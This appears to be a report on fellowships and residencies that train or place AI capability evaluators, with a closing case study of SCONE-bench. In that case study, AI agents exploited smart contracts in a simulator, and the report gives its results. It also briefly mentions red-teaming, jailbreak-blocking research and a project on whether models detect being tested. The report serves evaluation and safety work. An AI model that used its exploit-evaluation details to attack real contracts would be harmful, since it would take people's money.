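ERA invited applications for a winter 2027 fellowship with three tracks: AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. ERA has treated AIxBio as a separate fellowship with its own application form, so its absence from these tracks does not necessarily mean that ERA has dropped biosecurity. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* lists the same three tracks for the AI program that ran alongside the first AIxBio cohort. For summer 2026, ERA again announced three tracks and added that applications for AIxBio would open soon.

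Timing is better evidence, and it suggests that a winter AIxBio cohort is unlikely. ERA had closed applications for the first cohort by early November and made its final offers by the end of the month. It is now early December, and ERA's published plans for January 2027 include 30 to 35 fellows in the three AI tracks and no biosecurity cohort. A summer cohort is still quite possible, since ERA didn't advertise the 2026 summer program until spring.

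People who want to learn evaluation at ERA may be better off in the technical AI safety track. ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists measuring and eliciting dangerous capabilities among that track's topics. Eliciting a capability means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a test doesn't understate the danger. The program lasts ten weeks and pays £10,000, but fellows must find and pay for their own housing. The best fellows can continue as paid research scholars for six months or more. Applications for winter 2027 closed in September.

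### Pivotal's biodefense fellowship

Pivotal, a London organization known for its AI safety fellowships, ran its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship from August 3 to October 2, 2026. It planned for at least 20 fellows, who would each meet weekly with a mentor and separately with a research manager. Fellows received £6,000 to £8,000 for the nine weeks, along with travel, weekday meals and help with accommodation. Applicants did not need a background in biology. Coefficient Giving recommended a grant for the program.

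Pivotal uses "biodefense" to mean the systems that protect people once prevention has failed, such as outbreak detection and protective equipment. AIxBio was one of eight project areas. Five of the 17 mentors were at Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on masks and cleaner indoor air, and two had ties to SecureBio. If 20 fellows had split evenly among the areas, two or three would have worked on AIxBio, and some of those projects might have been about policy or safeguards. Pivotal's regular AI safety fellowship also covers AIxBio and is probably a better choice for a would-be evaluator.

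### SPAR's part-time projects

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) offers remote projects that take 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. The Cambridge hub helped it add biosecurity in spring 2026. Participants don't need research experience, although some mentors want particular skills.

SPAR is the only program here whose projects can be counted. It listed 137 for that spring, including 13 with a biosecurity label. Only one of the 13 also had an evaluation label. In that project, Ying-Chiang Lee of RAND, a policy research organization, proposed to study the biosecurity risks of "AI scientists," AI systems that carry out research, and to design tests of AI agents based on specific threats. Another project assessed whether biological AI models could help screen DNA orders for new or AI-designed threats. It would give participants practice in measuring models, but its aim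 was to improve a defense. So one of the 13 projects was dangerous-capability evaluation, or two if any testing of AI models counts. More than half of the 13 were about policy or mapping the field, on subjects such as China's DNA screening practices and the oversight of high-containment laboratories.

SPAR expected to accept more than 200 people for just over 80 projects in fall 2025, or about 2.5 per project. At that rate, around 30 people worked on biosecurity in the spring, two or three of them on the RAND project.

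About 20 of SPAR's 137 projects had an evaluation label, and almost all of these were outside biology, on topics such as whether a model can detect that it is being tested. A biologist who wanted to learn to build evaluations could have joined one of them and applied that skill to biology later. SPAR also had four projects labeled as cyber risk. In one, Fred Heiding planned to expand a benchmark of AI-assisted scams, which is closer to cyber evaluation than anything in the biosecurity stream.

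### The Cambridge Boston fellowship

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In a job advertisement, *Program Lead, AIxBio*, it sought someone to design a new AIxBio fellowship from May 2026 onward, with SecureBio and Coefficient Giving among its partners. The lead had to be able to engage credibly with mentors and fellows working on capability evaluations, so CBAI evidently expects some projects of that kind. In July, it was about to open applications for a fall cohort.

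CBAI's AI safety fellowships are the best guide to the likely terms. Fellows in its nine-week *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* received $10,000, and those from outside the area got free housing. Its spring program offered up to 15 places and required permission to work in the US, which would rule out many of the foreign applicants whom ERA helps with visas.

| Program | Length | Size | Money and housing | Share of evaluation work |
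| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERA AIxBio, winter 2026 | 8 weeks, full time | Perhaps 8–12, judging by ERA's AI streams | £5,250 and housing | One of four suggested directions |
| ERA AIxBio, summer 2026 | 10 weeks, full time | Perhaps 8–12 | About £6,560 and housing | Project mix unclear |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full time | At least 20 planned | £6,000–£8,000 and help with housing | Part of one of eight areas |
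| SPAR biosecurity, spring 2026 | 3 months, part time | About 30 (estimate) | Remote; participants can keep a job | One project in 13 |
| CBAI AIxBio | 9–10 weeks if like its AI safety programs | Up to 15 on the same basis | $10,000, with housing for non-locals, on the same basis | Some; amount unclear |

### A cheap trial

Short fellowships appeal to people with established careers mainly because they can return to their jobs if the work doesn't suit them. A hospital doctor or a software engineer, for example, can take two months' leave to try one. SPAR participants don't have to stop working at all. BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon*, which the Cambridge hub helped organize, was an even shorter way to try the field. It was open to people with no biosecurity experience, and one of the prizes was a fast track into CBAI's fellowship.

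Short programs are also fairly cheap for funders. ERA's summer stipend was well below the one MATS offered for the same season, even without counting the money MATS provided for computing. But stipends are only part of the cost. ERA also paid for housing and travel, and every program needs staff. CBAI offered its AIxBio program lead at least $110,000 a year, enough for 11 of its summer stipends.

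Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that people use these programs as trials. A 2024 ERA fellow said the fellowship had let them explore a new research area and test their fit for it. Braithwaite left medicine for biosecurity after joining an invitation-only group that meets in Cambridge every Monday, which shows that a career changer can find the field through a few good contacts and that a fellowship isn't always necessary. SPAR wrote that past participants had found part-time and full-time roles in AI safety, but didn't say how many. Pivotal argued that biodefense is so short of people that a single cohort could matter a lot, but it made that prediction before its first cohort had begun.

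A good trial should also put some people off. A virologist who spends eight weeks on evaluations, finds the programming tedious and goes back to the laboratory has learned something useful and saved an employer from a bad hire. None of these organizations has reported how many fellows decided against the field. Under Braithwaite's measure, that virologist would count as a failure unless the laboratory job was in biosecurity.

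### Learning a second field

Eight weeks of full-time work is about 320 hours and ten weeks is 400, while a SPAR project can take from about 65 to 260 hours. Fellows spend some of that time reading, choosing a question and writing up their results. A software engineer could learn enough biology in this time to understand a threat model, but probably not enough to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. A biologist could learn to run an existing benchmark, and might write a few new tasks with a lot of help from an AI coding assistant.

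The gap seems hard to close quickly. SecureBio's mentors at MATS expect fellows on evaluation projects to arrive with both kinds of skill, and even some of the Python-trained biologists in the ABC-Bench comparison made programming mistakes. Neither fact shows what a fellowship teaches. To measure that, an organizer would have to ask fellows to build a small evaluation in the first week and a similar one in the last. None of the four organizations has reported doing this, although CBAI wanted its program lead to develop ways of assessing fellows' outcomes and could include such a test from the start.

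The objection is weaker when fellows work in pairs. ERA and Pivotal both allow group projects, so a biologist could write the tasks while a machine-learning engineer builds the agent setup. Neither would master the other's field, but each would learn to work with someone from it, as people on evaluation teams tend to do. A fellow writing a policy paper alone would get much less of this practice, even in the same cohort.

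More time would also help. Pivotal offers up to two extra months for strong projects, and about 90% of the fellows in its last AI safety cohort who applied for an extension got one. A biodefense fellow who got the full extension would have about four months, well short of the year that CAISI wanted from its lead biologist.

Others can add time by moving from one program to the next. The programs share some mentors. Gary Abel of Fourth Eon, who led SPAR's project on DNA screening, also has a MATS stream, according to MATS's *Gary Abel*. A beginner might start with a part-time SPAR project, go on to ERA or CBAI, and then apply to MATS with relevant work to show. This would make each short program more useful than its length suggests, but it would also make the programs' results harder to add up, because a person who went through three of them before joining SecureBio could be counted as a success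 in all three.

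## Technology policy fellowships in Washington: Horizon, TechCongress and RAND

Some fellows in the short biosecurity programs write policy papers, while fellows in Washington take full-time jobs in the offices that make policy. Two nonprofits, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, place technical people in Congress and federal agencies, and Horizon also places them in think tanks. RAND hires biologists on fixed terms to run evaluations in-house. Of the three, only RAND offers posts designed for evaluation work, although a small TechCongress program has sent several people to CAISI.

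### Open Philanthropy's first class

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem Remco Zwetsloot had in 2019 while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. He kept meeting people who knew AI well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

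Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, agreed to fund a fellowship on a trial basis. Zwetsloot ran it as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, then turned it into a separate nonprofit, Horizon. For the first class, in 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow. This included grants to some host organizations and the cost of running the program.

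Open Philanthropy named all 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. There was no cyber category, although one AI fellow joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and another CSET's CyberAI project. The biosecurity fellows included a doctor, a lawyer and a former health reporter. None of the 15 profiles describes a job testing AI models.

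### How Horizon trains and places fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says applicants for its 2026 class answered written questions, had interviews and did short paid work tests. It planned to make most offers by the end of November 2025. Applications for the 2027 class closed on August 30, 2026. Training runs from January to March, followed by matching and placement, which end by summer, according to Opportunity Desk (2026), a website that advertises fellowships.

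The training is remote and part time, so fellows can keep their jobs. In 2023 it took roughly ten weeks. Fellows learn how the federal government works, practice writing memos and analyzing policy, and hear from people who have spent years in Washington. Horizon looks for people who already know a technical field and teaches them to be useful in a policy office, which is close to the reverse of a MATS mentorship. The training doesn't cover building model evaluations, so a biologist would have to learn that elsewhere.

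After training, fellows talk to possible hosts, and both must agree to the match. Horizon then pays for one or two years of full-time work. A fellow can spend one year at a think tank and another in Congress or an agency, in either order. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. Examples Zwetsloot gave in 2023 included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia.

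Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and junior fellows, mainly recent graduates, earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below private-sector levels to avoid attracting people who would not accept a government salary afterward. For 2027, the Horizon Fellowship pays $78,000 to more than $190,000, a range that reflects a new senior level.

In July 2026, Horizon also began recruiting for a faster program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes it as a response to an "urgent shortage" of government staff with the right expertise. The fellowship is for people who can contribute to an executive branch office from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists AI evaluations, cybersecurity, biosecurity and intelligence analysis among the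 relevant kinds of expertise. Fellows typically need two to six years of experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows start at $250,000.

This is the Horizon program most likely to supply evaluators, since some of the host offices could test models. But people who can start work at once don't need much training, so the program would mainly help agencies hire existing evaluators. Horizon is willing to pay them much more than its regular fellows, which suggests that such people are hard to hire at ordinary government salaries.

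### How many fellows, and in which fields

Horizon has grown, but published totals of its fellows don't all measure the same thing. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, reports that more than 50 fellows had been placed. Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* puts the number at more than 80 by early 2026. That summer, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni.

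Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives 150 as the number of fellows placed, but the sentence it quotes from Horizon's 2025 review covers all of Horizon's programs, which had "made possible the transitions" of more than 150 people into technology policy. Those programs include the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote course with mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* notes that the course began in April 2025 and had 45 participants in its second cohort. The 150 may therefore include people who took the course and then found a policy job but were never Horizon fellows.

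The better figure for the fellowship is therefore 80. If it covers the classes of 2022 to 2025, the three classes after the first averaged about 22 people. Longterm Wiki gives a cohort size of 27 but no year.

Horizon's later totals don't break fellows down by field. The early 2026 advertisement describes the fellows as working "primarily in AI and biotech policy," and in 2023 the only fellow outside those two fields worked on space. If a third of all fellows worked on biosecurity, as in the first class, about 27 of the first 80 did, but this is a guess based on one small class. The number working on cybersecurity is even harder to estimate, because Horizon has usually treated it as part of AI policy or as a skill that a fellow happens to have.

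### What the alumni figures count

Horizon wrote in its call for the 2026 class that all of its alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service positions or to graduate programs. It named a Senate committee, the Government Accountability Office and the Pardee RAND Graduate School among their destinations.

So the 100% includes students and people in policy jobs outside government, which under the wording could include jobs at an AI company. Horizon's other figure, more than 90%, is for alumni who moved into full-time policy or government positions, so the rest probably went back to university. The 90% figure covers what people did right after the fellowship, not how many were still in government two or three years later, although Longterm Wiki labels it a retention rate.

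Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. According to Zwetsloot, Horizon selects people who are willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run, so many of its alumni would presumably have looked for government jobs anyway. They might not have found them, since agencies hire slowly and people from outside Washington have few contacts there. Horizon could test whether the fellowship makes a difference by following up applicants it narrowly rejected, as MATS could.

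None of these figures shows how many alumni test AI models.

### Security engineers in Congress

TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and congressional committees. It placed 14 in 2025 and, according to its announcement, wanted 20 for 2026. Its *Where They're Serving* lists offices for 15. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* also names a 16th person, who had supported senior leaders at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, but doesn't list an office for them.

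Several of the 15 had worked in security. The table shows four of them.

| Fellow | Earlier security work | Office | Subjects in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Reichert | Cryptography architect at LinkedIn | Sen. Ron Wyden | Data privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection |
| Stephen Duraiswamy | Cybersecurity assessments for the Government Accountability Office | Rep. Matt Van Epps | Cybersecurity, plus science, space, energy, finance, trade and education |
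| Kent Keil | AI strategy and cybersecurity; Marine Corps veteran | Sen. Mike Rounds | AI, data, quantum technology, workforce |
| La Chiara Landrum | Cybersecurity research | House Appropriations Committee | Tracking of committee proceedings and other modernization |

Reichert's new duties match past skills most closely. Duraiswamy has to cover most of what a small House office handles, and Landrum's work seems to use data skills more than security ones. Three fellows in the class have cybersecurity among their subjects, but none has biosecurity. None of the fellows tests models, which is unsurprising because Congress has no laboratory for it.

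A year of this work would probably make a security engineer better at explaining technical risks to officials, a skill CAISI wanted in its cyber recruits. It would do little to improve the engineer's hands-on skills, which go out of date quickly in a field where models improve every few months.

### Fellows at CAISI

TechCongress also created an AI Security Fellowship, which put mid-career and senior technologists in federal agencies for a year. TechCongress asked for at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in a relevant field. It said fellows might research model assessments and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), prepare threat assessments, and advise engineers building automated capability evaluations. The program was meant to help agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Applications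 are closed.

TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists six AI Security fellows, and four of them clearly worked at CAISI:

- Jason Liang worked with AI developers and other agencies to evaluate models for national security risks.
- Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey worked on measuring the capabilities of large AI systems.
- Ben Edelman led the Agent Security team.
- Peter Cihon led industry partnerships and standards development.

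A fifth, Candace Moix, is listed at CAISI in the heading of her entry but at a branch of the Department of Health and Human Services in the text. The sixth served at the Department of Energy.

Liang and Kwegyir-Aggrey were in evaluation roles. Edelman may well have been too, since finding out whether an agent is secure usually involves attacking it, but a team leader might instead mainly write guidance. Two or three of the six were therefore evaluators, a far higher share than in any other policy fellowship with a published list of hosts.

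These people did not learn evaluation from the fellowship. Kwegyir-Aggrey already had a PhD and studied how to evaluate AI systems, and Edelman had a computer science doctorate from Harvard. The program gave CAISI a way to bring them in outside its own hiring process, which may have helped a great deal at a small center with trouble recruiting. The listing gives no later jobs for the six, so it doesn't show whether the evaluators stayed after their year.

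Liang is the best example of someone who moved from policy to testing. Before joining CAISI, he had been a technology policy fellow in the House of Representatives. He had also been a product manager at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, so the fellowship was only part of his preparation.

### RAND's biosecurity residencies

RAND advertised for a Biosecurity Research Resident to run the biological part of the AI evaluation team at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The team tests large language models and biological AI models, such as tools that design proteins or learn from genetic sequences.

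The resident carries out or oversees most of the evaluation steps described at the start. The resident first develops threat models for severe biological risks, specific enough to test, then designs and runs evaluations of whether AI could help someone past the main bottlenecks in those threat models, and interprets the results. The resident also briefs policymakers and oversees a portfolio with more than five people and more than $10 million in funding.

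RAND required expertise in a field such as virology, molecular biology or biosecurity, and the ability to assess what AI models can do and connect it to a threat. Experience with AI research or model training was preferred but not required. Expertise in capability evaluations was one of several preferred backgrounds, and an applicant could have expertise in bioterrorism or biodefense instead. A senior biologist could therefore get the job with little evaluation experience and gain it while working with the team's machine-learning engineers.

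Even for the lower of the RAND fellowship's two grades, applicants needed a PhD and three years' experience, a master's degree and six years, or a bachelor's degree and eight. Pay ranged from $141,800 to $267,100. The appointment lasts two years, and RAND can renew it for a third and may offer a longer-term job after that. CAISI required its lead biologist to have one year of evaluation experience, half the length of the basic RAND appointment.

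In a second advertisement, RAND sought a resident to evaluate AI-enabled biological tools. RAND does not say how many residents it has, but the person running the biological work leads a team that includes other Biosecurity Research Residents. That implies at least three posts, if RAND has filled them all.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the research the team is meant to do. It reports that AI agents could carry out initial interactions with specialized biological tools, which might lower the expertise people need to use them. It calls for targeted tests of whether agents can also design things with the tools. Fifteen people wrote the report, so a resident on a project of this size would get plenty of practice working with other specialists.

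Both advertisements list the same places where RAND alumni have worked, including the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, Congress, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU AI Office and UK AISI, several of which test models. But the list seems to cover RAND alumni in general and has no numbers or job titles, so it is weak evidence of where residents go next. Because residents start in an evaluation role, better evidence would be the number who still test models a year or two after their term ends.

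| Program | Length | Who it is for | Evaluation work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon Fellowship | 1–2 years | Technical people new to policy | Rare, judging by the 2022 class |
| Horizon AI Rapid Response | Not stated in the call | People with 2–6 or 10–15 years' experience | Possible; depends on the office |
| TechCongress congressional fellowship | About a year | Technologists | None in the 2026 class |
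| TechCongress AI Security Fellowship | 1 year | Technologists with 7 or more years' experience | 2–3 of 6 fellows |
| RAND biosecurity residency | 2 years, renewable to 3 | Experienced biologists and biosecurity researchers | The main task |

### Evaluators and the people who use their results

Judging by the published lists, policy fellowships mostly produce people who commission and read evaluations rather than conduct them. Open Philanthropy's first class, TechCongress's congressional classes of 2025 and 2026, and the six AI Security fellows total 50 people with named hosts. Two or three were evaluators, all at CAISI. Horizon's later classes could raise that share slightly, since some of its fellows have worked at the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. But the only one whose work there is public studied export controls, including whether they could reduce combined AI and biological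 risks.

Governments still need people who can interpret evaluations. A Senate aide who read about Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network, for example, would need to know that the network had no defenders. An aide drafting a law that requires tests would have to decide who runs them, whether a model's safeguards stay on and who sees the results, and a bad choice could waste the work of many evaluators.

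How well fellows can interpret evaluations depends on what they knew before they arrived. A cryptographer can probably follow a cyber evaluation without much help, but an arms control lawyer may find it harder to judge whether a benchmark of laboratory tasks is relevant to weapons. Horizon could help its fellows understand evaluations better by adding a week in which they run a simple one and try to break it. The week would cost little, and it would also help a few of them decide whether to do such work for a living.

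Some fellows take up the subject later. Jassi Pannu, the doctor in the 2022 class, spent her fellowship at the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins. She then became lead author of *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a commentary in *Nature* that begins with tests of GPT-4o as a laboratory assistant at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Her work has helped shape the debate over which biological tests matter most, though writing about tests is a different job from running them. She had also held positions at Google AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before the fellowship, so her interest in AI probably didn't come from it.

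The skeptic is right about what these programs produce, and they are a poor way to fix a shortage of evaluators, but they are not a poor use of money. Zwetsloot doesn't claim they can solve even the broader shortage of technical staff, and has said that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves" because government needs the expertise permanently in-house.

### The dispute over funders' influence

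Horizon's funding has attracted far more attention than its training. In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's role. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

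Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that this network would draw lawmakers toward speculative dangers and away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board.

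Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals." He said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon has a written policy of refusing money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

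The criticism returned in 2025, this time over controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed out that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that host organizations decide what the fellows do. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

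Neither Politico nor the Examiner reported a case in which a funder told a fellow what to do. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his plan to license AI companies, and Banks's office did not answer a similar question about the chip bill. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. The reporting shows that fellows were in a position to influence legislation, but not that they changed any of it in a donor's favor.

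Horizon's answers also leave open whether the program attracts people who already share its funder's concerns, in which case the funder wouldn't need to give instructions. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Politico found that this language was gone from Horizon's page by 2023. The split between Republican and Democratic offices doesn't show whether fellows share these concerns, because both parties include people who worry about AI risk and people who dismiss it. An anonymous source told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views varied widely, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. An anonymous survey of each class would be better evidence of their views.

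Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot has said that Horizon needs a wide range of donors, but he did not tell Politico what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon could meet the demand for disclosure from David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, by publishing that share each year, which would cost almost nothing.

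The dispute matters for model testing because funders worried about catastrophic risk want, among other things, more evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A fellow who persuades a Senate office to require tests for biological misuse advances the funders' goal, even if no funder asked for it. RAND has a similar problem because Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million in 2023 to study biosecurity. A RAND spokesperson said that strict rules kept funders from influencing its findings. Whether any of this is improper depends partly on whether the tests are worth having. If they are, the funders have paid for a public service that the government was slow to provide.

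The politics have since become harder for anyone with ties to effective altruism. In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and the Pentagon's research chief called the movement's ideology dangerous (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Horizon had named the department as a possible host when it recruited its 2027 class that summer. Those fellows start looking for hosts in the spring, and the number placed in executive branch offices will be an early sign of whether the attacks have made agencies reluctant to take them.

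## Fellowships run by AI developers

An AI developer can sponsor and host fellows and then hire them, whereas Horizon has to find its fellows a host in Washington and has no evaluation jobs of its own to offer them afterward. Anthropic has run a fellowship since early 2025, and OpenAI started one in September 2026. Anthropic's fellowship includes a stream closely related to cyber evaluation, but neither company has announced a biology track.

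### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic planned its pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 people, who would spend six months on AI safety research. The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows so far. Anthropic researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and work on it full time, usually aiming to publish a paper. Fellows can work remotely or from shared offices in Berkeley or London. They need permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

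Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, an annual rate of about $200,000, and gives them about $15,000 a month for computing. Their pay is more than two and a half times the stipend MATS will pay in winter 2027, although MATS also covers housing.

Anthropic's fellowship also seems harder to get into. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of training programs, repeats an estimate from the online forum LessWrong that about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants got in. That would be just over 30 people, a plausible size for one cohort, but the estimate is secondhand and isn't tied to a specific cohort.

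Anthropic's fellowship program has five workstreams: AI security, AI safety, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and society. AI security is the one for aspiring cyber evaluators. Applicants to it have an advantage if they have done penetration testing, reported software vulnerabilities or won bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). Experience with machine-learning experiments also helps, and all fellows must be fluent in Python. Some fellows work on making models more capable, so not all Anthropic fellows should be counted as safety researchers.

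None of the five concerns biology. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students, lists no biosecurity track for January 2027 either. One earlier fellow worked on a related problem, developing a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful. Anthropic used the method in safeguards meant mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though someone could do that project well without knowing much biology.

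Anthropic wants biological expertise, but it seems to prefer hiring people who have it to training them. In *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the company was recruiting analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

### Fellowships for experts from other fields

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Fellows use the company's internal evaluation tools to design evaluations of how well Claude reasons in their field. Applicants need a PhD or similar research experience and must already use Claude Code, a coding assistant, daily in their work. A biosecurity version could combine a virologist's judgment with Anthropic's engineering, but the company hasn't announced one.

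Anthropic also opened a Residency this autumn for professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and senior engineers. Residents stay for six weeks to six months, are paid at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, and get time to study machine learning. A computational biologist might qualify, but a laboratory virologist probably would not.

### OpenAI's pilot and other developers

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April. The pilot runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, so it has no graduates yet. Its priorities include safety evaluation and "high-severity misuse domains," which could cover both biology and cyber. OpenAI named cybersecurity among the backgrounds it wanted but did not mention biology. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI promised a monthly stipend but did not state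 the amount or the cohort size.

OpenAI's fellows get credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's regular fellows also work mainly with public models and tools. Both groups therefore miss much of what distinguishes in-house evaluation, such as testing unreleased models or turning off safeguards. But they learn to work much as outside researchers do, and could take those skills to a nonprofit.

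Both companies house fellows at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) lists Google and its DeepMind unit among the other developers with similar programs.

| Program | Length | Pay | Access | Cyber or biology? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic AI Security Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Mainly public models; about $15,000 a month for computing | Cyber |
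| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | 4 months | $100,000–$167,000 in total | Internal evaluation tools | Neither |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | Frontier models and a computing budget | Depends on the project |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | Credits, no internal systems | Either is possible |

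### A cyber evaluation built by fellows

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues set out to measure how much money AI agents could steal by attacking smart contracts. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that hold and move money without a person approving each transaction. A flaw in one can let an attacker take money directly, so researchers can run the attack in a simulator and count the proceeds, whereas flaws in ordinary software are hard to value in money.

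The team built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Three language models screened the attacks to remove thefts that depended on deceiving someone or stealing a private key, and people settled disagreements. The agent got a contract's code, a simulated copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a working attack. To pass, it had to increase its balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency, a threshold meant to exclude trivial gains. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and the team converted the proceeds to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

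| Test | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole benchmark, ten models combined | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Thefts after the models' knowledge cutoffs, combined | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone, thefts after June 1, 2025 | 20 | 13 | $3.7 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

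The second row is better evidence of skill than the first, because the models could have learned about the older thefts during training. But two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, and Opus 4.5 got about $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from one of them. The dollar totals and the finding that proceeds had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year therefore depend heavily on how much money a few contracts happened to hold.

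Xiao and colleagues knew about the outliers but had a good reason to count dollars. A success rate would have scored GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 equally on a contract they both exploited, even though GPT-5 took $1.12 million from it and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million.

The paper goes too far in concluding that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits. It had already excluded thefts that relied on deception or stolen keys, and it gave the agents contracts known to be flawed.

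The last test avoids the second problem. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each made one attempt at 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, and each found two new flaws. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218 before wages. One of the flaws was certainly exploitable, because a real attacker used it to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in May on contracts from 12 newer thefts. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for $35 million in simulated proceeds, about 75% more than the next-best model. These contracts differed from those in the earlier run, so the increase from $4.6 million doesn't by itself measure progress.

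The original project's two lead authors, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, were trainees who built the benchmark with mentoring from Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng. The work required enough knowledge of blockchain security to decide what counted as a fair test, and enough engineering skill to run hundreds of isolated copies of a blockchain. It also required recognizing the risk that models had memorized past thefts, and trying to warn owners about newly discovered flaws. A security researcher who programs well could start with most of these skills.

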